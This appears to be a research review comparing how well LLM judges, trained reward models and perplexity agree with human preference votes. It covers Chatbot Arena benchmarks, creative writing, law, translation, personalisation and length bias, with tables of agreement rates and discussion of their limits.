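| Verdict-only judge | A few tokens |
| LatentGRM | 64–79 steps |
| J1, comparing a pair | About 500 tokens |
| Rubric judge in Yuan and colleagues' test | 582–721 tokens |
| J1, grading both answers separately | 600–800 tokens |

Running a pairwise judge on both orders of the responses doubles the compute it needs, and taking five votes multiplies it by five. A rubric judge that does both generates roughly 5,800 to 7,200 tokens for each pair.

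Total computation increases less than these figures suggest, because the model also has to process the prompt. If the prompt has 900 tokens and the judgement 600, writing the judgement multiplies the number of tokens processed by about 1.7, close to the factor of 1.8 that Jayarao and colleagues measured. Waiting time increases much more, because the model generates the judgement one token at a time.

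The extra computation an LLM judge uses doesn't guarantee a better prediction. On the three benchmarks in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, GPT-4o averaged 73.0% as a judge, while the Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B, which gives each response a single score, averaged 83.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current judges are far stronger, but a model this small could beat it only because it was trained on preference data.

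Some designs use the computation selectively. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) makes five quick attempts in parallel and writes out its reasoning only if they disagree too much (the threshold is 80% agreement). *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) keeps the single score and trains a language model to write the reasoning that helps the reward model most. This system picked the correct answer in 92.7% of maths pairs, compared with 86.0% for the 70-billion-parameter J1.

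## Which signal agrees most with people on the same general chat votes?

In 2024, the best LLM judge agreed with chat users slightly more often than the best reward model (67.7% versus 66.6%) on a large shared test. A reward model from 2025 has since scored 77% to 80% on the same votes, well above the judges in the same comparison. That model did much worse on some other human choices, so part of its lead may not carry over. Perplexity was not in the test, but its results elsewhere suggest it would come last.

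### A shared test from Chatbot Arena

The votes are part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat models on preferences.) They sampled 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons so that 20 popular models appeared about equally often. They favoured preference-tuned models because they expected the answers to be harder to tell apart. After removing duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, they kept 16,038 of the remaining votes. These came from 6,120 people writing in more than 120 languages, with just over half the prompts in English.

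The agreement figures exclude ties. Whitehouse and colleagues report about 10,200 pairs in the vote test, which is probably the number left after removing ties. If so, 36% of the votes were ties, which is in line with other Arena data.

Frick and colleagues ran most judges with two prompts, one from Arena-Hard and one from AlpacaEval. Both are automatic benchmarks that use a judge to rank chat models. The table gives the judges' results with the Arena-Hard prompt.

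| Signal | Kind | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Several judges combined | Judge | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 67.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Judge | 66.5% |
| Athene-RM-8B | Reward model | 64.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | Judge | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 62.4% |
| Always the longer answer | Simple rule | 59.8% |
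| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Reward model | 59.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 56.6% |

Agreement with people depended more on which model was used than on whether it was a judge or a reward model. It varied by 5 points among single judges and by 10 among the 13 reward models, but the best judge, GPT-4o, and the best reward model, Athene, were only about one point apart. That gap is barely larger than chance could produce. If the two chose differently on a quarter of the 10,200 pairs, sampling error alone could separate them by a point.

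The longer answer won 59.8% of these votes, so a signal has to agree with people more than about 60% of the time to do better than always choosing the longer answer. Five of the 13 reward models didn't, including Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, so size did not guarantee better agreement. Athene may have had an advantage, because several people who created PPE also worked on the Athene models and may have trained them on data that resembles Arena votes.

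### Mathematics and other kinds of prompt

Frick and colleagues also split the votes by type of prompt. The judges in this table again used the Arena-Hard prompt.

| Prompts | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Athene-RM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72.6% | 71.8% | 68.6% |
| Hard | 68.5% | 69.3% | 66.4% |
| Easy | 68.5% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| Instruction following | 67.5% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Code | 67.7% | 68.1% | 66.9% |
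| English | 67.8% | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| Other languages | 67.6% | 68.5% | 67.9% |

The judges' clearest lead was on mathematics, where GPT-4o beat Athene by four points. The set had 2,564 mathematics prompts, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. A judge can work through a problem before deciding, while a reward model has to detect any error in a single pass.

But the lead depended on the judge's prompt. With the AlpacaEval prompt, GPT-4o scored 68.2% on mathematics, slightly below Athene, and Claude scored 66.7%. Under Arena-Hard's standard prompt, the judge must write its own answer before comparing the other two, while AlpacaEval's requires little more than a verdict. Writing an answer first probably accounts for most of the difference. This step seems to have been unnecessary on easy prompts, where GPT-4o did slightly better with the AlpacaEval prompt (70.0%) than with Arena-Hard's (68.5%).

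### When one answer is correct and the other is not

PPE has a second part that uses no votes. Frick and colleagues took questions with answers a program can check from five benchmarks, and sampled 32 answers to each question from the same model. They dropped most questions that the model nearly always got right or wrong. For each remaining question they drew five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, which gave about 12,700 pairs. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, differences in style between models can't reveal which one is correct.

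The best reward model and the best judge were level overall, with different strengths:

| Material | Athene-RM-70B | Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval prompt | Always the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 77% | 81% | 66% | 48% |
| Mathematics | 79% | 86% | 63% | 50% |
| Graduate-level science | 59% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Code | 68% | 54% | 52% | 31% |
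| Checkable instructions | 62% | 58% | 57% | 52% |
| Mean | 69% | 68% | 59% | 46% |

Athene's advantage on code may reflect an ability to recognize correct programs or just a bias toward shorter ones. The longer program was correct only 31% of the time, so always choosing the shorter one would have scored about 69%, as good as Athene. Claude scored 54%, little better than guessing.

Changing the prompt lowered Claude's score by nine points here, compared with two points on the votes. On mathematics, the drop was 23 points. The prompt probably also explains why later papers disagree about GPT-4o's score on the correctness pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues list it as 57.6%, while Liu and colleagues, in their paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, list it as 67.1%. Their figures for GPT-4o on the votes, 67.1% and 67.7%, match Frick and colleagues' results with the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts respectively.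 A judge's score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a table that names only the model can be ten points off.

Finding errors is also a different skill from predicting votes. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B agreed with voters only 59.1% of the time, less than the length rule, but it ranked third on the correctness pairs with 64%.

### Scores since 2024

In 2025, LLM judges got much better at identifying correct answers but hardly any better at predicting people's votes. The table combines results from Frick et al., Whitehouse et al. and Liu et al.

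| System | Kind | Votes | Correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Judge | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Athene-RM-70B (2024) | Reward model | 66.6% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1, built on Llama 3.3 70B | Generative reward model | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| J1 70B, 32 judgements per pair | Generative reward model | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | Judge | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 68.0% | 76.5% |
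| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Generative reward model | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | Reward model | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | Reward model | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Reward model | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| The same, with extra relabelled data | Reward model | 79.8% | 87.2% |

DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before answering, beat GPT-4o by more than nine points on correctness and by 0.3 points on votes. J1's training similarly raised the underlying Llama model's score by 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 points on votes.

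Reward models did better than both. DeepSeek's two 27-billion-parameter models are useful to compare because Whitehouse and colleagues list the same 237,000 preference pairs for each. The model that outputs a single score agreed with voters 68.3% of the time, and the one that writes a judgement first agreed 64.7% of the time. Sampling 32 judgements and using another model to help combine them raised the second figure to 67.2%, still below the first.

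The smallest Skywork reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, came within a point of J1 70B on the votes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored nine points higher than DeepSeek-R1, the best judge in the table. If that score is sound, the 2024 order has reversed, with reward models now ahead of judges, and predicting crowd votes depends mainly on training with a lot of well-curated preference data.

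The judges in the table are old, though, and PPE vote scores for the frontier models of 2026 are hard to find. Wang and colleagues still included the votes in their September 2026 tests of diffusion reward models. Other researchers use only parts of PPE. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested their compressed judge on its instruction-following pairs. Studies of newer judges often use newer votes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 on about 1,400 Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. *DSArena* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a third judge with human votes on data-science reports. Agreement on those votes isn't comparable with a PPE score, because the paired answers may be closer or further apart in quality than those in PPE.

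The judges' plateau at 66% to 68% is well documented only up to mid-2025. Current models are far more capable, and some of that added capability may help them predict votes, but the 2025 results give little reason to expect a large gain from better reasoning alone.

### Could noisy votes explain the plateau?

Noise probably explains part of it. Each PPE pair has only one vote, from the visitor who wrote the prompt, so the data can't be used to calculate how often people agree with each other. The highest agreement an automated signal could reach is therefore unknown.

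Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a typical voter matches the majority view on 80% of pairs and that all pairs are equally hard. A signal that matches the majority on a share m of pairs then scores

0.8m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.2 + 0.6m

GPT-4o's 67.7% would mean that it matches the majority on about 80% of pairs, and Athene's 66.6% would mean about 78%. Noisy votes lower every signal's measured agreement and shrink the differences between signals, here to 60% of their true size.

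That isn't enough to explain J1's small gain on the votes. If its 7.2-point gain on correctness had carried over to the majority's preferences, its agreement with the votes should have risen by about 4 points under the formula, ten times what Whitehouse and colleagues measured. It's more likely that voters were often choosing between two acceptable answers, where being better at finding errors doesn't help.

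Skywork's results, if they reflect only the model's skill, are also evidence against a ceiling near 68%. Under the formula, the model would have to match the majority on 99.7% of pairs to score 79.8%, which is very unlikely for an 8-billion-parameter model. Either voters are more consistent than the example assumes, or something other than skill raised the score.

Some of the test votes, or close copies of them, may have reached the training data. Frick and colleagues called leakage "a very real possibility" for any public benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained their models on public data and released them several months after PPE came out, although they took steps to remove test material. The pattern across models isn't clear evidence of a leak. The Llama 8B version beat the Qwen3 8B version by 6.7 points on the votes, but it also led by about 10 points on RM-Bench, which contains no votes,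 and a leak confined to PPE wouldn't explain that lead.

A test on newly collected human preferences gives more reason for caution. *Open Rubric System* (2026) took 1,000 questions and 1,000 writing requests from the logs of a live product and had annotators compare two models' answers to each. The table compares the new Skywork model with its 2024 predecessor, which has the same size and base model.

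| Skywork model (8 billion parameters) | PPE votes, Chinese | Product questions | Product writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-Llama-3.1 v0.2 (2024) | 62.2% | 61.7% | 77.7% |
| Reward-V2-Llama-3.1 (2025) | 79.6% | 64.0% | 76.3% |

The new model gained 17 points on the PPE votes but showed no measurable gain on the product data, where each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Either leakage or learning the particular tastes of Arena's visitors would produce this result. In both cases, the model's PPE score is a poor guide to how well it predicts other people's choices.

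*DualEval* (2026) provides some independent evidence that a reward model can exceed 70% agreement with Arena votes. It tested two reward models, one proprietary and one public, on 891 votes with a clear winner. The proprietary model agreed with 75% overall and the public one with 62%. The figures were 74% and 60% on general prompts, and 88% and 71% on mathematics, though from only 120 pairs. The votes and prompts differ from those used to test the judges of 2024 and 2025, and the proprietary model's developers may have trained it on similar data. Still, those judges probably fell some way short of the highest achievable agreement.

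### Where perplexity would probably fall

No published study seems to have scored all three signals on the same general chat votes and reported their pairwise agreement with people. *Artificial Hivemind* comes closest. It tested all three on open-ended requests but measured correlations. *HREF* reports pairwise agreement for judges and for the perplexity of a human-written answer, but its main comparison has no reward model.

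Judging from separate studies, perplexity would probably agree with the PPE votes less often than the best systems from 2024 do. On earlier sets of human votes, perplexity picked the answer people preferred about 50% to 56% of the time, while the lowest-scoring reward model on PPE reached 56.6%. Perplexity would have to do at least 10 points better on PPE than on those earlier votes to match the best 2024 systems.

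That is unlikely, because PPE seems to be the harder test. Starling-RM-34B scored 71.4% on Lambert and colleagues' older human datasets but only 62.9% on the PPE votes. The PPE answers also come from strong, tuned models, so nearly all are fluent and fluency can't separate them.

Total likelihood would probably do even worse, because it tends to favour short answers. If the longer answer wins about 60% of the time, always picking the shorter one would match the voters about 40% of the time. These estimates come from different models and voters, so they are much better evidence for the ranking, with perplexity last, than for any particular score. Anyone with an open model could check them fairly easily on the public PPE data.

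### Why RewardBench scores don't settle the question

RewardBench is the most widely used test of reward models, and researchers have also run LLM judges and perplexity on all or some of its pairs. The standard version has 2,985 pairs. Its creators checked the labels by hand and did not collect crowd votes, so the labels show which answer should be preferred.

Liu and colleagues list scores for eight open reward models that predate Skywork-Reward-V2 and for two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eight reward models beat both judges on RewardBench, scoring 89% to 95% against the judges' 87% and 84%. The order reverses on the PPE votes, where the reward models scored 59% to 64% and the judges about 67% to 68%.

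Such a lead can come mostly from pairs that aren't chat. ArmoRM, one of the eight, beats GPT-4o by 9 points on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 4 on its safety pairs, but by less than a point on either set of chat pairs (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *RIGHTDIFF*). According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, RewardBench also favours reward models trained on preferences written by GPT-4. Scores on RewardBench are now close to the maximum.

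Li's best result for perplexity, 77.1%, is higher than any judge's score on the PPE votes, but it isn't comparable with those scores. It also isn't comparable with published RewardBench scores, because Li used 5,120 pairs, far more than the standard RewardBench set contains.

RewardBench 2, from 2025, has the same limitation. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as 1,865 cases in six groups: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties group, each case has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25%. A signal that ranked the chosen answer above each rejected one 90% of the time, independently, would get 0.9³ = 73% of cases right. A signal that scores in the seventies on RewardBench 2 can therefore be much better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones than a signal with a similar score on pairs.

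Even on this benchmark, results for the same family of models vary widely. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports 79% for GPT-4o mini as a judge, while Liu and colleagues list the larger GPT-4o at 64.9%. GPT-4o mini is unlikely to be 14 points better than the full model, so the two teams probably prompted or scored their judges differently. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* also reports 87% for Qwen3 32B, and describes the six general models tested there as comparable to or better than the median of 174 reward models.

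## Does the order change in specialised and subjective work?

The order changes with the domain. On Reddit stories and websites, reward models trained on tens of thousands of votes from the same source agree with people more often than general LLM judges do. In law, where such votes are scarce and a wrong answer can look right to anyone who doesn't know the statute, the best general judge leads by almost nine points. Neither reward models nor LLM judges predict well what would suit a particular person. None of these studies tested perplexity, whose better results on qualities such as readability came from ratings of single texts.

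### Stories from Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses upvotes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt. The story with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. Upvotes also depend on how long a story has been visible, so the researchers only used pairs in which the winner was posted later and still led by at least 25%. The longer story won 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. That left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

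| Signal | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Reward model with a single score, trained on the Reddit pairs | 78% |
| Generative reward model, trained to give only a verdict | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge | 73.1% |
| Generative reward model, trained to reason first | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, judge | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1, judge | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 58.1% |

The judges had a fair chance because the researchers tried several prompts for each model family on 500 training pairs and kept the most accurate one. Some prompts explicitly told the judge to predict which story Reddit users would upvote.

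The generative model scored about six points lower with written reasoning. It learned from reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which was right only 70.2% of the time as a judge, so the model may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its explanations.

Careful selection of the votes mattered more than their number. The researchers trained small reward models on much larger sets of Reddit pairs, one with over a million. Accuracy levelled off at about 65% without the rule about timing and at about 70% without the length balancing. Without the length balancing, the model also strongly favoured the longer story in most pairs.

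Fein and colleagues also tested their best reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the story the model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin between the top and bottom of 64 stories, although stories from the same two language models may be similar. On five other tests of writing quality, which mostly use edited machine-written drafts, the model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest. It seems to have learned what Reddit readers like in human-written stories, and little of that carried over to machine-written prose.

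### Creative writing matched for correctness

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to isolate taste. They had 20 language models write everything from adverts to poetry, and removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or obvious departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the texts were similar in length. The benchmark contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

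| Signal | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
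| OpenAI o3 | Judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The four reward models that output a single score averaged 52.7% and the 14 judges 53.9%, so neither group did much better than guessing. One generative reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in one language, but the three generative models averaged about 65% over both languages. Ying and colleagues report the 81.8% as the result for generative reward models as a group and conclude that judging taste may require written reasoning, yet several judges that reason at length, such as o3, did badly. It isn't clear why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did so much better than a related model twice its size, and I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

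The figures for single-score reward models are also not very reliable. Nvidia built one of the four for mathematics, the others date from 2024 or earlier, and two of them have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The researchers treat large swings between genres as a sign of unstable judgement, but some genres have very few pairs. The percentages suggest that Chinese poetry has only 11, so a few lucky picks can move a score by 30 points.

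Newer judges still often disagree with the annotators. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a sample of the same pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and Qwen3-32B with reasoning 63.9%. Adding written criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57.2% and barely changed the others'.

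The annotators saw a clear difference between the texts in these pairs. The median winner in English scored 3 and the median loser 2, and in Chinese the medians were 3 and 1. The judges' choices apparently reflect a different standard of good writing, and more reasoning doesn't correct that.

### Websites that people try out

A website is hard to judge from its code, because a game can compile and still freeze on the second screen. On Code Arena, part of Arena, users ask for a website, try versions by two anonymous models and vote. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used 6,858 non-tied votes from July 2026. They had GPT-5.6 Luna operate each site for up to 30 steps, clicking and typing as a visitor would, and gave the evaluators the record of screens and actions.

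One evaluator was Gemini 3 Flash, prompted as a judge. Another was a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on 20,160 earlier votes from the same site.

| Evidence | Gemini 3 Flash | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 65.6% | 68.2% |
| Code and record of use | 69.1% | 70.2% |

Elsewhere, Chi and colleagues give 70.8% for the reward model, apparently because the amount of code it received varied. With either figure, the reward model leads by only one or two points when both evaluators have the record. Gemini gained 3.5 points from the record, which is more than that lead, and a single screenshot accounted for two of those points. GPT-5.6 Luna, tested as a second judge, gained nothing from the record.

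The quality of the record also matters. When the researchers replaced purposeful use of the sites with random clicking, one reward model's score fell from 70.1% to 67.3%, and from 75.0% to 70.0% on games. In a separate experiment on games, adding a written list of actions and reasons to the code did not improve the score, while adding video frames raised it by about 1.6 points.

The researchers chose both judges partly because they were cheap, and a stronger judge might close a gap this small. The result is therefore modest evidence for training on votes and better evidence for letting an evaluator see what the voter saw.

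### Data-science reports

Users of *DSArena* upload their own data, receive a full analysis from each of two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. Three current LLM judges compared 500 of these pairs of analyses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the users 67.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna 66.2%. *DSArena* did not test a reward model.

The near-identical totals hide a consistent difference in what people and judges chose:

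| Report chosen | People | Average of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More files produced | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Finished sooner | 37.4% | 31.1% |

Each row excludes pairs that were equal on that feature. Choosing the report with more figures would have matched people's preferences no less often than any judge did, at least where the counts differed. In their explanations, the judges focused on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support.

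The 500-pair sample may exaggerate the appeal of figures and pages. Across all 2,038 votes on the site, the report with more figures won 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4%. A random sample of 500 would hardly ever differ that much from the full set of votes, so either the sample wasn't random or the researchers counted differently. People and judges saw the same 500 pairs, though, so the comparison between them is still valid.

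In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while people chose it in 15 (40.5%). Thirty-seven pairs are too few to show that people preferred the less correct report. The judges also decided which report was more correct, which biases the comparison in their favour. Still, a user who wants to understand a dataset may not check the statistics, and a judge that does check them can mispredict that user's vote.

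### Law

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter labelling process. About 30 language models answered questions on Chinese law, and legal annotators used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question. A program or a language model scored the answers against the rubric. A person then checked each pair, and the benchmark includes only the 1,331 pairs on which that person agreed with the automatic scores. The preferred answer is therefore the one that better meets a legal standard, which may not be the one a client would prefer.

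Claude Opus 4.7 was the best judge, and the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best reward model with a single score.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling and applying legal rules | 91.8% | 77.1% |
| Extracting information from documents | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| Analysing facts and evidence | 87.0% | 84.1% |
| Predicting sentences and outcomes | 87.5% | 79.7% |
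| Drafting legal documents | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| All pairs | 86.9% | 78.1% |

The gap is widest on tasks where the evaluator has to know the law and narrowest on those where it has to weigh facts and evidence. Claude also leads by 11 points on extracting information from the documents, so legal knowledge doesn't fully explain the gap.

Some general models did not beat the small reward model. GPT-4o scored 74.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.8%. The best generative reward model scored 78.3%, level with Skywork.

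Judges improved more when given the missing knowledge than when asked to reason better. When Huang and colleagues showed them the reference answers, Claude's score rose to 91.8%, GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7% and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%. Some gain was inevitable because the labels are based on the same answers. Asking judges to write their own rubrics first produced no consistent gain, and Kimi K2.5's score fell by nine points.

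### Translation and summaries

Translation researchers were training models on human ratings before ChatGPT appeared. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared one of these, a 550-million-parameter model from 2022 called CometKiwi, with two general models on pairs of translations that human raters had scored close together. The two general models had performed best in an earlier test of the same pairs.

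| Direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |

CometKiwi scored highest on translations into Chinese and nearly matched the best model on those into German, but was clearly behind in both directions into English. It averages 68% over all four directions, and the others each average about 72%. Every score is a whole percentage, which suggests only about 100 pairs per direction, so the six-point lead into Chinese could be chance. CometKiwi still did well for a model much smaller than the others.

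Gehrmann also tested whether evaluators can tell if a summary is supported by its source, using 7,793 individually rated summaries in several languages. A dedicated model trained on ratings from the same collection reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human raters. The prompted judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached at most 0.50. Those two judges agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed with one another on 73%. The judges seem to share a standard that differs somewhat from the raters'. Gehrmann notes that quirks in the annotations could explain some of the gap, since a model trained on the collection can learn them and a prompted judge can't.

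### Answers tailored to one person

Chatbots increasingly use what they know about a user, and the best answer then depends on who is asking. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three annotators compared generic answers with personalised ones. They saw facts about a real user, such as an interest in music, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each fact made them prefer the personalised answer.

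| Evaluator | Correlation with average human rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, judge | 0.38 | 4.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge | 0.36 | 3.43 |
| GPT-5.4, judge | 0.31 | 3.52 |
| Small trained reward models | about 0.3 | – |
| Qwen3.5 27B, judge | 0.18 | 3.49 |
| Gemma 4 31B, judge | 0.11 | 3.41 |
| Annotators | – | 3.18 |

Every judge overrated personalisation. Llama overrated it most, yet its ratings rose and fell most closely with the annotators', since a judge can rate answers far too high and still put them in roughly the right order.

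The annotators' ratings had a correlation of just 0.33 with one another, but this disagreement explains only part of the evaluators' low scores. If each rating is a shared taste plus independent noise, an evaluator that captured the shared taste perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the average of three annotators. The best judge's correlation was about half that. The annotators were also guessing what someone else would want, so even a perfect score would not show that an evaluator can predict what the user wants.

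Training helped much more with a narrower question. Zhang and colleagues asked the same annotators whether each of 3,969 facts should affect the answer to a given prompt. The annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the judges marked 40% to 60%. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the annotators at an F1 score of 0.52, where 1 means finding every relevant fact and no others. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on some of the annotators' answers raised its score from 0.42 to 0.64. The test covered only five prompts, but the gap is large.

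*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer follows a user's known criteria and the other avoids them. Across three topics, Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time, compared with 66% to 75% for the best single-score reward model and 49% to 68% for models fine-tuned for personal preferences. By default, the evaluators did not see the user's profile, so they could beat guessing only because the intended answers were also better in general. Annotators did rate those answers somewhat more helpful. The results are therefore weak evidence about which evaluators can predict an individual's taste.

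### Does one pattern fit?

A tempting rule is that trained models lead where there are many votes of the right kind, and judges lead where votes are few or an answer takes knowledge to assess. It fits the Reddit stories, the websites, the summaries and the law. But most of these comparisons set a small trained model against a much larger judge, which mixes the effect of training with the effect of size. Comparing models with the same or a similar base separates the two:

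| Base model | Test | Prompted as judge | Trained to score | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Reddit stories | 58.1% | 78% | 43,827 from the same forum |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Law | 67.4% | 70.9% | Skywork's general pairs |
| Qwen3 8B | Law | 75.7% | 78.1% | Skywork's general pairs |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Law | 65.8% | 72.6% | 39,000 legal pairs labelled by GPT-5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Law | 75.7% | 73.0% | 39,000 legal pairs labelled by GPT-5.2 |

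Training helped in four cases out of five, even in law. The judges' lead there probably comes from the knowledge contained in the largest general models, since no single-score model in that comparison had more than 8 billion parameters. A large reward model trained on lawyers' choices might do better than either, but none of these studies includes one. The 39,000 legal pairs can't substitute for lawyers' choices, because GPT-5.2 chose the winners.

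Several results don't fit the rule. CometKiwi was trained on human ratings but did worse than general models on translation into English. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B led by 13 points on matched creative writing in English without training on those annotators' choices. A reward model trained on nearly 44,000 votes on stories scored close to chance on most other writing tests.

That last failure exposes a weakness in the rule. Votes on stories look like the right kind of data for judging stories, and only a test on new material showed that they weren't. The rule can explain any result after the fact unless "the right kind" means votes from the same sort of people on the same sort of answers. Under that strict definition, it makes the testable prediction that a reward model trained on enough votes from data-science users should learn how much they value figures and predict their choices better than the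 judges' 66% to 67%.

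## Which features of an answer mislead each signal?

A longer, neatly formatted or familiarly worded answer can win a comparison without being better. LLM judges and reward models often favour length and formatting more than people do, while total likelihood strongly favours short answers. The order of the answers affects only judges that compare them side by side. These biases don't always lower agreement with people, because voters have biases too.

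A bias raises a signal's agreement with voters if they share it. Suppose two answers are equally good and 60% of voters pick the longer one. A signal that always picks the longer answer agrees with 60% of those votes, while one that ignores length agrees with only 50%. If voters don't care about bullet points, a signal that favours bullet points gains no agreement on evenly matched pairs and loses agreement when the worse answer has them.

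### Length

In PPE, the large set of Chatbot Arena votes, people chose the longer answer about 60% of the time. Frick and colleagues also scored each signal on only the votes that went to the shorter answer. Always choosing the longer answer should get none of these votes right, but it got 6.1%, perhaps because the rule and the subset used slightly different measures of length.

The last column below estimates how often each signal chose the longer answer across all the votes. For example, GPT-4o chose the longer answer on 47% of the pairs where voters preferred the shorter one. Those pairs make up about 40% of the total, so GPT-4o must have chosen the longer answer on about 78% of the other pairs to reach its overall score. Its estimate is therefore 0.4×47 + 0.6×78 ≈ 66%.

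| Signal (2024 or earlier) | Agreement when the shorter answer won | Agreement on all votes | Chose the longer answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 6.1% | 59.8% | 100% |
| Starling-RM-34B, reward model | 39.2% | 62.9% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, judge | 45.3% | 64.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge | 52.3% | 67.3% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, judge | 52.7% | 67.7% | 66% |
| Athene-RM-70B, reward model | 55.8% | 66.6% | 62% |
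| Nemotron-4-340B, reward model | 62.7% | 59.3% | 49% |

Any signal that uses length as a clue will do worse on votes where the shorter answer won, so a score near 50% on those votes doesn't mean that its choices were random. GPT-4o and Claude chose the longer answer five or six percentage points more often than voters did, and Starling twelve points more often, while Athene came close to the voters' rate. Nemotron showed no preference for length, which put it first on the shorter winners but near the bottom overall, because voters did prefer longer answers.

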